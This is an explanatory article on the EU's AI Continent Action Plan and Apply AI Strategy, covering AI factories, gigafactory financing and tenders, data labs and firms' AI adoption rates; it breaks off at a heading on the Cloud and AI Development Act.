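# The EU's AI Continent Action Plan and Apply AI Strategy

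## Why the Commission turned to competitiveness, and what the two plans are

The AI Continent Action Plan and the Apply AI Strategy are policy documents of the European Commission, the executive arm of the European Union (EU). The Commission published the action plan on 9 April 2025 and the strategy in October 2025. The action plan covers computing power, data, skills, the use of AI and the rules that govern it. The strategy covers the use of AI in industry and public services in more detail. Both respond to a worry about economic growth, since European companies build few of the leading AI models, own little of the computing infrastructure that runs them, and have been slow to adopt them.

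Both documents are Communications, which set out what the Commission intends to do but are not legally binding. When the Commission announces in one that it will build supercomputers or simplify a law, someone still has to pass a regulation, approve the funding or run a tender, and any of these steps can come late or turn out differently from what was announced.

### Who has to act

The Commission drafts EU laws and manages EU spending programmes. To become law, a draft usually needs the agreement of the directly elected European Parliament and of the Council, which is made up of ministers from the 27 member states. The EU's long-term budget needs the consent of the Parliament and of every government in the Council. Member states also pay for much of what the plans describe and have their own AI strategies. Most of these strategies take the EU's older Coordinated Plan on AI into account,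 though to varying depth, according to the OECD's *Set enabling conditions for AI development and uptake in the European Union*.

The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC), an EU body founded in 2018 and based in Luxembourg, is responsible for supercomputers. Its board consists of the Commission, 37 participating states (some of them outside the EU) and three private members, according to EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories/AI Gigafactories* (2026). EuroHPC buys the machines together with the states that host them. Its powers come from Council regulations, which the Council amended in 2024 to let EuroHPC serve AI start-ups and again in 2026 to widen its mandate. The European Investment Bank, the EU's public lender, is involved in the financing.

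### The Draghi report

In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, asked Mario Draghi, a former European Central Bank president and Italian prime minister, for his personal view of Europe's competitiveness. The European Commission published his report a year later as *The future of European competitiveness* (2024), usually known as the Draghi report.

Draghi's argument starts with productivity. In 1995 EU labour productivity was 95% of the American level, and it has since fallen below 80%. Draghi attributed most of the widening gap to digital technology, because Europe produced few large internet companies and its other firms were slow to adopt the technology. Excluding the main technology sectors, productivity in the ten EU countries he examined grew by 0.6% a year between 2000 and 2019, against 0.8% in the United States. Draghi noted that even this comparison may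 understate technology's role, because American finance and professional services also gained from it.

The EU also trailed the United States in AI and cloud computing. American developers had built about 70% of foundational AI models since 2017. Three American companies held over 65% of the European cloud market, while the largest European provider had 2%. AI start-ups in the EU attracted 6% of global AI start-up funding, compared with 61% for American ones. In 2023, 30% of large EU businesses had adopted AI, but only 7% of small and medium-sized ones had.

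Draghi's best-known figure is his estimate that Europe needs an extra €750–800 billion of investment a year, or 4.4–4.7% of the EU's output in 2023. This covers decarbonisation and defence as well as technology. Private investors have historically supplied about four-fifths of productive investment in Europe, and Draghi doubted that they would finance an increase on this scale without public support. The EU itself can't offer much, since its annual budget is little more than 1% of the EU's output, while national budgets total nearly half.

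Europe had fallen behind despite ample savings. EU households saved €1,390 billion in 2022, compared with €840 billion for American households, but much of the European money passes through banks, which are poor judges of young technology companies. Draghi thought more venture capital would not solve the problem by itself, because the low level of investment was largely a result of start-ups' weaker prospects. He argued that national rules split the single market, making it harder for start-ups to grow across it, so they seek less capital. Of 147 European start-ups that reached a value of over $1 billion between 2008 and 2021, 40 moved their headquarters abroad. Industry also faced electricity prices two to three times those in the US.

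The last cause, regulation, mattered most for what came later. Draghi counted around 100 EU laws on technology and over 270 regulators active in digital networks. In writing, he commended the aims of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, and the GDPR, its privacy law, but objected to their complexity and overlaps. He was blunter when he spoke about the report, saying of this legislation, "We are killing our companies", according to the Italian news agency ANSA (2024). The AI Act had entered into force only the month before and imposed no duties yet, so it was too early to measure any such effect from it.

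Part B of the report contains the detailed proposals. Draghi wanted EuroHPC to expand and to give far more of its capacity to AI. Small innovative firms could get free computing time in return for equity options, royalties or dividends, which would then finance new machines. A new "EU Cloud and AI Development Act" would combine the measures on computing, AI and cloud services. He thought it was too late to build rivals to the American cloud companies across the whole market, so Europe should keep a foothold where security requires it and concentrate on using AI in industries where it is already strong. To do this, he proposed a plan for ten sectors, including cars, energy, pharmaceuticals and defence, in which companies would pool data and be protected from antitrust enforcement.

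Economists liked Draghi's diagnosis better than his remedies. The Centre for European Reform, a think tank, agreed that productivity and the investment gap were the right place to start. Bruegel, an economics institute in Brussels, objected that Draghi measured the digital industries too narrowly and therefore recommended mostly hardware and infrastructure. It said his own evidence pointed to growth in digital content services as the more important economic driver. The objection also applies to the action plan, whose firmest numbers are for hardware too.

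### From the report to the April plan

In January 2025 the Commission adopted the Competitiveness Compass, a Communication that sets its economic programme for the following years. Von der Leyen described it as "basically the translation of the Draghi report" (IEU Monitoring, 2025). The Compass included plans for AI gigafactories, which are computing sites much larger than any EuroHPC runs, and for a European preference in public purchasing of critical technologies. At the AI Action Summit in Paris in February, von der Leyen announced InvestAI, an initiative to mobilise €200 billion for AI, including €20 billion for gigafactories.

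Two months later, the European Commission's *AI Continent Action Plan* (2025) repeated these promises and added dates. It also contains much of Draghi's list, including the name of the cloud act and most of the ten sectors, but not the exchange of computing time for equity.

| Domain | Main promises | Promised date |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | All selected AI factories fully operational | End of 2025 |
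| | Official call for AI gigafactories | Last quarter of 2025 |
| | Proposal for a Cloud and AI Development Act | By first quarter of 2026 |
| Data | Data Union Strategy | Third quarter of 2025 |
| | Data Labs attached to AI factories | By end of 2025 |
| Adoption | Apply AI Strategy | Third quarter of 2025 |
| Skills | AI Skills Academy | Second quarter of 2025 |
| Compliance | AI Act Service Desk | July 2025 |

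The Commission set measurable targets for computing. New machines would more than triple EuroHPC's AI capacity, and the EU's data centre capacity would at least triple within five to seven years. Its main proposal for data was the Data Lab, a service that cleans and pools data from several AI factories in the same sector and links it to the EU's shared data spaces. Only 13.5% of EU companies used AI in 2024, but the chapter on adoption sets no percentage target. To increase adoption, the Commission relied on the upcoming Apply AI Strategy and on the European Digital Innovation Hubs, local advice centres for smaller firms and public bodies, which were to become "Experience Centres for AI" from December 2025.

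The skills chapter has the longest list of small measures. Its centrepiece is the AI Skills Academy, a single point of access to training in developing and using AI. The academy would pilot a degree in generative AI and an apprenticeship programme, bring in researchers on fellowships and help women return to the profession after a career break. For the wider workforce, the Commission planned to use the innovation hubs, citing a survey in which 61% of adult workers would need new skills because of AI and 15% had received training in AI tools. It also hoped to attract foreign specialists through research grants, recruitment offices in partner countries and an EU Talent Pool. Little of this existed when the plan came out. A repository of AI literacy practices was already online and the academy had a place in an EU funding programme, but Parliament and Council still had to approve the Talent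 Pool. There is also reason to doubt how much the measures can achieve. Education is a national responsibility, and Draghi had judged the results of about €64 billion in EU spending on skills to be limited, partly because governments would not go beyond loose coordination.

The fifth domain, compliance, concerns the AI Act. This law sorts AI systems by risk. It bans a few practices outright. High-risk systems, which are those in uses that the act lists as dangerous to health, safety or rights, face its strictest duties short of a ban. Some others, such as chatbots, must meet transparency rules, and most systems face hardly any new obligation. General-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks, stand outside these tiers. Their providers have separate duties, heavier for the most powerful models, under the supervision of the AI Office, a department of the Commission. The act entered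 into force on 1 August 2024, and its original timetable had four steps:

- 2 February 2025: the bans (a footnote in the action plan misprints the year as 2026);
- 2 August 2025: the rules on governance and on general-purpose models;
- 2 August 2026: most other rules, including those for high-risk systems;
- 2 August 2027: the rules for high-risk AI in products that existing safety laws already cover.

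In April 2025 the Commission still treated this timetable as settled. It offered a service desk to answer companies' questions and promised that guidance would be ready before each set of duties began. But it also opened a consultation that asked companies about "possible simplification" of the act itself.

### AI factories

The AI factories had progressed further than any other part of the plan. An AI factory is a public EuroHPC supercomputer suited to AI, together with data, training and support staff for its users. EuroHPC chose seven sites in a first round and six more in March 2025, making up the 13 counted in the action plan. In October 2025 it added six in Czechia, Lithuania, the Netherlands, Poland, Romania and Spain, bringing the total to 19 in 16 member states (EuroHPC JU, 2025). There are also 13 "antennas", national support centres that have no large machine of their own and whose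 users work remotely on a factory's computer in another country. The EU and the participating countries have committed over €2.6 billion to factories and antennas, according to EU Reporter's *Artificial intelligence*.

Start-ups apply through a single online gateway. Companies can choose from three kinds of access (Playground, Fast Lane and Large Scale), and small firms get free tailored support. Scientific AI projects have their own track, which gives them an allocation for a year. Their review takes about one month, compared with six months for the largest traditional research projects.

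The new supercomputers have come more slowly than the services. With all 19 sites chosen, EuroHPC planned 15 new AI supercomputers and one major upgrade, enough to raise its AI capacity fivefold. Judging by the site-by-site list in EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Update* (2026), none of the 15 was running in January 2026. In the meantime, six factories were serving users on older computers, and ten were waiting for new systems. LUMI-AI in Finland, one of the most important of the new machines, was ordered only in the summer of 2026, for €388 million (Stanciuc, 2026, *Europe has ordered a €388M AI supercomputer from its own state-owned champion*).

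The remaining three factories use machines from earlier EuroHPC programmes, and more of this hardware is in place. JUPITER in Germany is running and ranks among the ten most powerful computers in the world. Alice Recoque in France should arrive in 2027, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026). Greece inaugurated Daedalus on 19 October 2026 and planned to let users in gradually from December, as EconoTimes' *Greece Inaugurates Daedalus Supercomputer, Plans December Access* (2026) reported. The Commission did not keep its promise to have the factories fully operational by the end of 2025.

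### Was there enough money behind the plan?

The day after the plan appeared, Torchio (2025) published one of the first outside assessments, *A first look at the EU’s AI Continent Action Plan*, for the European Policy Centre in Brussels. Torchio welcomed the plan's direction but thought its scope was too broad for the resources. Only 10% of InvestAI's €200 billion was new money, for gigafactories, and the rest relied on existing digital funds and partnerships with private investors.

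If anything, the 10% figure is too high. The €20 billion that the Commission wanted to "mobilise" for AI infrastructure includes private money it hoped to attract with grants and guarantees. So Torchio was right that the plan contained little fresh public funding. The criticism was less accurate as a prediction of what would go wrong. The AI factories had committed funds and still ran late, with several machines stuck in procurement at the start of 2026, so a lack of money is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

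The worry about breadth has held up better. In April 2026 the Friedrich Naumann Foundation, a German liberal foundation, reviewed how much of Draghi's technology agenda the EU had delivered. Its report, *Competitiveness the European Way*, found progress on investment and legislation but large gaps in coordination, scaling up and above all adoption, especially among small and medium-sized firms. Building a supercomputer takes a budget and a contract, whereas getting a small manufacturer to use AI depends on national agencies, local hubs, training and the firm's own managers, most of which the Commission has little control over.

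## AI gigafactories and InvestAI: the money, the contracts and the bids

AI gigafactories are the most expensive promise in the action plan, and private companies are to build, own and mostly finance them. The Commission first presented InvestAI as the way to fund them.

### What the €200 billion consists of

Of InvestAI's €200 billion, €150 billion had already been pledged by investors and companies in the EU AI Champions Initiative, who said they would put it into AI in Europe over five years. Von der Leyen added the other €50 billion, including the €20 billion for gigafactories. The Commission planned to take its first contributions from existing programmes such as Horizon Europe and Digital Europe. No single fund holds the €200 billion. The private pledges were not binding, so it is hard to tell how much of that money would have gone into European AI anyway.

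The Commission described the €20 billion InvestAI facility as a layered fund, in which the EU budget would carry more of the risk so that private investors could carry less. The main public support will instead come from EuroHPC and the member states, which will buy computing time from the gigafactories. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) sets out the rules. It lists the InvestAI facility as "anticipated support" that a bidder may count on to fill a gap in its financing, but its chapter on the budget includes no money from the facility. The Commission also signed a memorandum of understanding on gigafactories with the European Investment Bank in December 2025, but this is not a loan agreement.

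### From the April promise to the July tender

In April 2025 the Commission wanted up to five gigafactories, each with more than 100,000 advanced AI processors. Its informal call for expressions of interest drew 76, for 60 sites in 16 member states. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president for technology, later put their combined value at more than €230 billion over three to five years, according to *EU to open call for AI gigafactories in early 2026* (2025). That is more than all of InvestAI, but the expressions of interest were not binding, so the figure is weak evidence of how much anyone would build.

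In January 2026, the Council widened EuroHPC's mandate through Regulation 2026/150, which limits the EU's share to 17% of the cost of a site's computing hardware and requires one or more participating states to pay at least as much. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) explains that the regulation allowed payment through either a direct contribution to the investment or a purchase of computing time. In its guidance before the tender, EuroHPC JU planned to let each consortium choose, but the tender of 30 July 2026 offers only the purchase, known as the off-take model.

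By then the official call was at least seven months late. One difficulty was that governments had to commit their share of the money before the call could open. In March 2026 the European AI Forum, which represents national AI associations, warned that the tight timetable was a significant challenge for governments, particularly where the 2026 budget was already settled (EAIF, 2026). States could use what remained of the EU's pandemic recovery fund, but that money had a deadline of August 2026.

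Eighteen member states have signed the agreement to buy computing time jointly, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November*. The Netherlands, Belgium and Austria are among the nine not on its list. A government that has signed owes money only if EuroHPC selects a site on its territory, and it has no say in which consortium wins. This limits national governments' control over who receives the payments, which matters because EU law restricts their subsidies to particular companies.

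### How the off-take contract works

The contract puts the cost of construction on the consortium and makes public authorities an early customer:

1. Consortia bid for either a medium or a large site. Independent experts help to score the bids, and EuroHPC's governing board ranks them.
2. EuroHPC signs a framework contract with each winner, along with a first purchase contract for computing time at an agreed price.
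3. The consortium raises the money, builds the site and installs the chips. It has at most 18 months from signature, and the site must pass a technical audit.
4. Once the site is ready, EuroHPC and the states start paying for computing time. The payments run for five years.
5. If the next EU budget provides the money, EuroHPC signs further purchase contracts, and the consortium has up to 12 months to expand the site to full size. The price per unit of performance may not rise.

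At the medium sites, half of EuroHPC's first purchase is for development platforms on which researchers and companies can train models, and half is ready-made AI services for public administrations and smaller firms. At the large sites, 60% is for platforms and 40% for services.

A grant would have reduced the amount a consortium has to borrow. With a purchase contract, it must borrow the whole sum, though it can show lenders a guaranteed customer. The contract protects taxpayers if a site is never finished, because payments don't start until the site works. It protects them less against weak demand, because the authorities must pay for their share of computing time whether or not they find users for it.

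The tender provides for up to seven sites, with these minimum sizes and EU contributions:

| | Medium sites | Large sites |
|---|---|---|
| Number of sites | 4 | 3 |
| First phase: minimum capacity per site | 25,000 H100-equivalents | 40,000 H100-equivalents |
| First phase: EU money per site | €100 million | €200 million |
| Second phase: minimum capacity per site | 75,000 H100-equivalents | 100,000 H100-equivalents |
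| Second phase: further EU money per site | Up to €400 million | Up to €800 million |

An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, a 2022 chip. Newer chips count as several, so a site needs far fewer than 100,000 of them to reach the full size. If each counts as four, 25,000 are enough. EuroHPC evidently expects newer hardware. Its indicative power figure for the first 40,000 H100-equivalents is 20–50 megawatts, or 500–1,250 watts each including all supporting equipment, while an H100 alone can draw 700 watts. The plans therefore now involve far fewer processors per site than the more than 100,000 advanced processors promised in April 2025.

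The sites would still be big by European standards. EuroHPC estimates JUPITER's capacity at around 24,000 H100-equivalents, so a complete large site would have about four times as much, and the first phases of all seven sites together would have about nine times as much. The American projects are much larger. A large gigafactory must eventually support 150 megawatts of computing equipment, whereas in 2025 the developers of the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, which OpenAI uses, were already planning for 1.2 gigawatts. Consortia may build beyond the minimum, but they get no extra EU money for it.

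### How much of the €30 billion is firm

The Commission presented the tender as a €30 billion programme. According to *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity* (2026), this consists of up to €10 billion in EU and national funding and at least €20 billion in private investment. The €20 billion is what the Commission hopes companies will spend, and it is separate from the €20 billion facility of 2025.

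So far, the EU has firmly promised money only for the first phase. That money comes to €1 billion, about 3% of the advertised €30 billion, made up of €100 million for each of four medium sites and €200 million for each of three large ones. The second phase could add €4 billion, with €1.6 billion for the medium sites and €2.4 billion for the large ones. The states would have to match the full €5 billion. The second-phase money depends on the EU's next long-term budget, which starts in 2028 and which governments and Parliament have yet to adopt. It also depends on a successor to EuroHPC, a new financing decision and the consortia's performance.

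The 17% limit may reduce the public share further. A large site needs about €1.18 billion of computing hardware (200 divided by 0.17) to receive the full €200 million in the first phase, and a medium site needs about €590 million to receive its €100 million. Buildings, general utilities and running costs don't count toward these totals. A consortium that reaches the minimum capacity with cheaper hardware will get less.

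A large site would have to spend €5.9 billion on hardware over both phases to receive the maximum of €1 billion. EuroHPC estimates the total investment at €4–5 billion or more per gigafactory, including buildings. A €4 billion site could receive at most €680 million, even if it spent everything on hardware.

By the same calculation, the seven sites would together have to buy €29.4 billion of hardware to receive the full €5 billion from the EU, leaving almost nothing of the headline €30 billion for buildings and power supply. So either the total investment will be well above €30 billion, or the public contribution will be below €10 billion. The consortia also have to raise the construction money before they receive any public payments, so they need much more capital at the start than the €20 billion figure suggests.

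### Who will use the sites, and whose technology will they run on?

Even if every public payment arrives in full, the EU and the states together will normally cover no more than 34% of the hardware cost. The rest has to come from commercial customers, and nobody knows whether there will be enough of them. Open Future describes the public purchases as "guaranteed demand", which fairly describes their purpose. To address the uncertainty about commercial demand, EuroHPC tests the business plans. Financial feasibility makes up 40% of a bid's quality score, and EuroHPC rejects any bid that scores below 60 out of 100 on that criterion. This should keep out the weakest projects, but the experts will still be judging forecasts. Much of the public share is also intended for small firms, which have been slow to adopt AI, and for public administrations.

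The most obvious large customers are the American cloud companies. EuroHPC lets a consortium sign them as anchor customers, which commit early to a large part of the capacity and so make a site easier to finance. In the March 2026 letter, EAIF called it inconsistent to give publicly funded capacity to the companies whose dominance the programme is meant to counterbalance. It wanted EuroHPC to reserve the capacity for European users, with priority for start-ups, smaller firms and research institutions, and to allow exceptions only with prior approval.

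The tender meets this request only in part. A company under EU control must lead each consortium, qualified staff of that company or of the site's host must run the core systems from within the EU, and operational data must stay in the EU. Anchor customers are exempt from some of these rules. They can run their part of the site in their own way, and the services they sell there need not meet the general conditions on sovereignty, which in the tender means European control over key technology and freedom from foreign jurisdiction. User screening still applies to the whole site, including capacity that an American cloud company resells. A public governance body must approve access in advance for users from outside the EU, but only where that access might raise concerns about the EU's security or strategic interests. EuroHPC also asks each consortium for a plan, with dates, to broaden its customer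 base.

EAIF's objection is not quite right, because the public money does not pay for the cloud companies' computing time. But public contracts do help finance a building in which those companies may be the largest tenants. The exemption also leaves a gap in the legal protection the sites are supposed to offer, because American law can require American companies to hand over data they store abroad. EuroHPC seems to have accepted this to get the sites built, and the demand problem would be worse without such customers.

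EU added value, the criterion that includes sovereignty, accounts for 12% of the quality score. Some related conditions also earn points under security, but financial feasibility still counts for considerably more.

*Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* (Stan, 2026) raises two main reservations about the programme: the small amount of committed money and the American origin of the chips. The Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to help the consortia obtain hardware, and it links them to the recent trade deal with the United States. EuroHPC encourages bidders to introduce European chips by the second phase but does not require it. It is stricter about software, where it expects a European-controlled system to be running within the fourth year of operation, after most of the five years of first-phase payments have passed.

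European chipmakers can still supply the gigafactories. In July, a consortium called ÆTHER announced that it would bid with chips from SiPearl in France and Axelera in the Netherlands, according to ServerNews' *Европейские ИИ-гигафабрики ÆTHER получат суверенные чипы Axelera и SiPearl* (2026). But the scoring makes such bids difficult because it favours whoever can buy the most powerful chips in bulk. A medium site with 25,000 H100-equivalents in the first phase gets 5 points for scale, while one with 50,000 gets 25. In November the Commission demanded even more powerful chips, which pushed consortia towards Nvidia's most expensive products, according to Economía Digital's *Bruselas endurece las reglas de las gigafactorías de IA* (2026).

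### The bids and the moved deadlines

Germany, Greece, Italy, Portugal and Spain back plans for the largest sites, as Haeck (2026) reported in *EU launches €30B push to build 7 massive AI data centers*. Only three large contracts are available, so some of these plans must fail or merge. EuroHPC allows joint sites in several countries if one site eventually reaches 75,000 H100-equivalents. It also gives credit for bids that serve more national ecosystems.

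Spain's preparations are the best documented. Its consortium includes the national and Catalan governments, the bank Santander, the construction group ACS, the telecoms company Telefónica and the AI company Multiverse Computing. In mid-November the Catalan government approved the sale of a site of more than 132,000 square metres at Móra la Nova, according to Segre's *Aprovada la venda del sòl per a la gigafactoria d’IA* (2026). Government membership of the consortium looks awkward, because EuroHPC had told states not to discuss the content of future bids with particular consortia.

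Most of the money for a full-size Spanish site has not been secured. Economía Digital's *España y Portugal, sin acuerdo para la gigafactoría europea de IA* (2026) reported in October that Spain and Portugal had committed €200 million to the first phase, the minimum for a large site, and that Spain had secured another €50 million for the second. The states' share of the second phase could reach €800 million. The two countries can raise their commitments later, but in October they had not agreed on a joint project.

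Another group announced its bid in November. *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory* (Stan, 2026) lists the network equipment maker Nokia, the telecoms operator Telia, the cloud companies Verda and Nscale, and the energy storage maker Skeleton. Nscale is British, but companies from rich countries outside the EU may join a consortium as long as the lead company and the host of the site meet the EU's conditions.

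EuroHPC originally set a deadline of 12 November 2026 for all bids. In October, it postponed the deadline to 3 December. On 5 November, it gave medium sites until 4 February 2027. At the end of November, it extended the deadline for large sites to 30 December, according to El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* (2026).

The reasons are in some dispute. Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) attributed the first postponement to a complete lack of offers. There may have been none when the article appeared on 22 October, but that was three weeks before the original deadline. Bidders for a contract worth billions have little reason to submit early, so a lack of offers at that stage is weak evidence that they weren't interested.

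In its notice of 5 November, EuroHPC JU gave a different reason, saying that member states needed time to complete their budget procedures and commit their money. This is plausible for the medium sites. Under the earlier guidance, a state with only a provisional commitment had to confirm it six weeks before bids were due. The new deadline moves that date from 1 October, when many national budgets were still drafts, to 24 December.

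But EuroHPC gave this explanation only for the medium sites, and it cannot account for the delays to the large ones. Unnamed sources told the news agency Europa Press that bidders for the large sites needed more time to prepare. That fits the Spanish case, where the land, the partners and reportedly the chip requirements were still changing in October and November. The bidders' interest seems real, but several were probably not ready.

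Neither competition had closed by early December 2026, and EuroHPC had chosen no winners. The Commission expects to award contracts in early 2027 and to see construction begin that year. That schedule is optimistic for the medium sites because their bids are not due until February. If EuroHPC signs the first contracts in mid-2027, the sites will have until the end of 2028 to open at their initial size.

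## Data, cloud capacity and the use of AI by firms and public services

More computing capacity does little for the economy if few companies use AI. The action plan left most of the work on increasing AI use to the Apply AI Strategy, which the Commission adopted on 8 October 2025.

The European Commission's *Apply AI Strategy* (2025) has three parts: flagship projects for ten industries and the public sector, measures that apply to all sectors, and a single forum to steer the work. Its guiding idea is a non-binding "AI first" policy, which encourages companies and public bodies to consider AI whenever they try to solve a problem, to weigh the benefits against the risks, and to build on European technology.

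The Commission committed around €1 billion to the strategy. All of it comes from existing funding programmes, as ANSA (2025) reported. Split evenly, that would be about €90 million for each of the 11 sectors, with nothing left for skills or advanced models. The annexes the European Commission published with the strategy give a target date for every action but no budget for any of them.

### Two sectors: health care and manufacturing

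| Sector | Main actions | Target date |
|---|---|---|
| Health care | Proposals to bring medical devices to market faster | 2026 |
| | AI drug discovery challenge | Last quarter of 2026 |
| | Network of AI-powered screening centres | Second quarter of 2027 |
| | Network of expertise on using AI in health care | Last quarter of 2027 |
| Manufacturing | Advanced AI models and agents for manufacturers | Last quarter of 2026 |
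| | "Acceleration pipelines" from laboratory to factory | Last quarter of 2026 |
| | Stronger testing facility for AI-powered machines | Last quarter of 2026 |

Health care has the longest list of actions in the strategy. The screening centres are to use AI tools to detect cancer and heart disease early, partly in areas short of specialists. They will also test how well each tool performs on local patients. A model trained on one hospital's scans can do worse on another's. Other hospitals could use the test results to decide whether to buy the tool. The winner of the drug discovery challenge gets computing time at an AI factory and advice on bringing the discovery to market.

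By late 2026 most of this was still in preparation. The Commission had proposed simpler rules for medical devices in December 2025. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Continent Action Plan delivers major milestones* reports that the €1 billion had been earmarked for funding calls and lists the screening network among the initiatives under way. The money still has to be awarded as grants, and the centres are not due until 2027. After that, adoption will depend on national health systems, which the Commission does not run. Fragmented health data and a lack of trust remain serious obstacles, according to *The European Union is deploying AI across strategic sectors*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site.

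In manufacturing, the main difficulty is that useful data is spread across many companies. One factory may have too few records of machine failures to train a model that predicts them, and its owner won't want to show those records to competitors. The Commission therefore plans to have trusted third parties pool the data while protecting trade secrets. Developers could use the pooled data to train models and AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. The acceleration pipelines would then support promising products until they are ready for use in a real factory.

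All three manufacturing deadlines fall at the end of December 2026, so the Commission had not yet missed them at the start of the month. Its preparation looks limited, though. EU manufacturing consists of 2.2 million enterprises, mostly small and medium-sized, but the Commission's two preparatory meetings on the sector drew about 25 experts in total, compared with around 800 participants at the meeting on the public sector.

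### Measures for all sectors

For small firms, the Commission relies on the European Digital Innovation Hubs. There are more than 250 of these advice centres, covering over 85% of EU regions. In their new role as Experience Centres for AI, they also offer training and help in finding data or computing power. The Commission planned a call in the second quarter of 2026 for European companies to offer their AI models and systems through the hubs.

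The Commission writes that small firms need "impartial advice" on which AI to use, but it also wants the hubs to promote European products. These aims conflict when an American or Chinese model would best meet a firm's needs, and the local hub might not tell the firm so.

The Frontier AI Initiative brings companies and universities together to work on the most advanced models. It includes EU-wide competitions to build open models, with free time on EuroHPC supercomputers for the winning projects. The resulting models would be widely available to public authorities, researchers and businesses. The Commission set the launch for the first quarter of 2026, and PubAffairs Bruxelles mentions a "frontier AI grand challenge" among the measures that followed. A companion strategy covers AI in science. Its main project, the Resource for AI Science in Europe (RAISE), starts with a pilot phase and is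 to pool money, computing time, data and researchers for basic research on AI and for its use in other sciences.

Public administrations are to get a shared toolbox of reusable, mostly open-source AI software, and the EU will fund up to four generative AI pilot projects. In a Commission survey, 52% of public managers said their administration had already introduced at least one AI solution. That is far above the figure for companies, but a large ministry with a single chatbot would count.

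To steer these measures, the Commission planned to turn its existing AI Alliance, a discussion network, into the Apply AI Alliance by the end of 2025. Companies, trade unions, researchers and civil society groups can use it to tell policymakers what is blocking AI in their sector. An AI Observatory, due in the second quarter of 2026, was to develop indicators of AI's use and effects. The strategy is hard to evaluate because the Commission chose the measures before settling how to judge them.

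### How many firms use AI?

The standard figures on AI use by firms come from Eurostat, the EU's statistics office. Its survey covers only businesses with at least ten employees, which leaves out the great majority of firms in the EU. A firm counts as a user if it uses any one of several technologies, such as text analysis, image recognition, text generation or machine learning. A company that drafts advertisements with a chatbot therefore counts the same as one that runs its production line with AI.

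In 2025, 20% of EU firms used AI, up from 13.5% a year earlier, according to Digital Watch's *AI use grows among EU enterprises in 2025*. National rates ranged from 5.2% in Romania to 42% in Denmark. Italy's rate doubled in one year, from 8.2% to 16.4%.

In 2024 about 41% of large EU firms used AI, compared with 12.6% of small and medium-sized ones. The overall rate is close to the lower figure because nearly all firms are small or medium-sized, so the EU can't raise it much unless more of them adopt AI.

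The strategy can't explain the 2025 increase, because it was published in October of that year and most of its measures had target dates in 2026 or later. Adoption was also growing quickly beforehand. Gruppo TIM's *The use of artificial intelligence (AI) technologies in the European Union* (2026) gives Eurostat's figure for 2023 as 8.1%, so the rate rose by 5.4 percentage points in 2024 and 6.5 in 2025. A similar rise in 2026 would be weak evidence that the strategy worked, since it might well have happened anyway. Faster growth among firms that had used a hub than among similar firms that had not would be better evidence.

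Newer surveys give much higher figures, but they measure different things. In a Eurobarometer survey from October 2026, 42% of small and mid-sized companies used AI or "algorithmic management", meaning software that helps organise work or monitor staff, sometimes without AI. Most described their use as limited and experimental, according to The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026). In the European Central Bank's euro area survey, 44% of employed people used AI at work at least weekly, and about 18% daily, according to Business Quarter's *Euro area workplace AI adoption reaches 44%* (2026). That survey counts workers rather than companies, and many people can use a chatbot at a company that has no AI project.

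### What holds firms back

*The effects of AI on Europe's productivity* (Colajanni, 2026), a study for Eurochambres, the association of European chambers of commerce, finds that small firms lag behind large ones in every country examined. It also finds that higher AI adoption goes together with higher labour productivity, most clearly for image recognition and process automation. The statistical method removes differences that stay constant over time, such as a country's long-standing industrial strengths. But firms may adopt AI because they are already becoming more productive, so the result does not prove that AI caused the gains.

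The study's foreword lists what firms need besides the technology: skills, investment, data, infrastructure and changes in how they organise work. The Eurobarometer results also point to cost and a shortage of skills as obstacles. Among manufacturers, pharmaceutical and electronics companies are ahead in adopting AI, while textile and food producers are moving more slowly.

The strategy's measures address some of these obstacles better than others. A hub can help a firm that doesn't know where to start, and training can help one whose staff lack skills, although the Commission was still working on the overdue AI Skills Academy in 2026. Cost is harder to address, because even if the whole €1 billion went to manufacturers, it would come to about €450 per enterprise. The Commission will fund shared projects rather than pay firms directly, and most firms will still have to pay for their own software,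 staff time and reorganisation. Reorganisation may be the hardest part for the EU to support, because it depends on managers who know the business and are willing to change how it works.

The Commission seems to accept that progress has been too slow. On 30 November 2026 von der Leyen received a blueprint for industrial AI from Jim Hagemann Snabe, her special envoy on the subject. It was due in March 2027, but the Commission brought it forward because AI was developing so fast, according to *Europe must accelerate to catch up in AI* (Vyggo, 2026). The blueprint makes ten proposals, each with a goal for 2030 and steps for the next 12 months, and names four conditions for success: simpler regulation, easier data sharing, certification of AI models and targeted financing. It also calls for Europe to have 15% of the world's computing capacity.

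Much of this repeats the Apply AI Strategy, and the blueprint is no more binding, as The News International's *EU unveils ‘industrial AI blueprint’ to lead global race* (2026) points out. Certification is the more interesting addition. A small manufacturer can't easily check an AI model itself, and a trusted certificate could spare it the work, as long as certification isn't too slow or expensive for the model's developer.

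### The Data Union Strategy and the data labs

The Commission published its Data Union Strategy on 19 November 2025, about seven weeks later than promised and on the same day as the digital omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws. The strategy, another Communication, aims to make more data available for AI, simplify data rules, and strengthen the EU's position when data moves across its borders.

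The data labs, which are to pool and clean data at the AI factories, serve the first aim. Much of their value comes from cleaning, because two hospitals may record the same diagnosis in different formats, and a developer has to reconcile these before training a model on both hospitals' data.

A developer can already apply to an AI factory for computing time and technical support. Whether a data lab can also supply a useful dataset is much less clear. The Apply AI Strategy's own timetable suggests that many sectors will have to wait:

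- access to operational data for robotics: last quarter of 2026
- dedicated datasets for telecoms: last quarter of 2026
- pooling of transport and car data: first quarter of 2027
- funding for more and better health data: last quarter of 2027

The labs also can't make companies share data. A car maker that has spent years collecting driving data has little reason to share it unless it gets something comparable in return. Technical services make sharing easier but don't give companies that incentive.

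### The Cloud and AI Development Act

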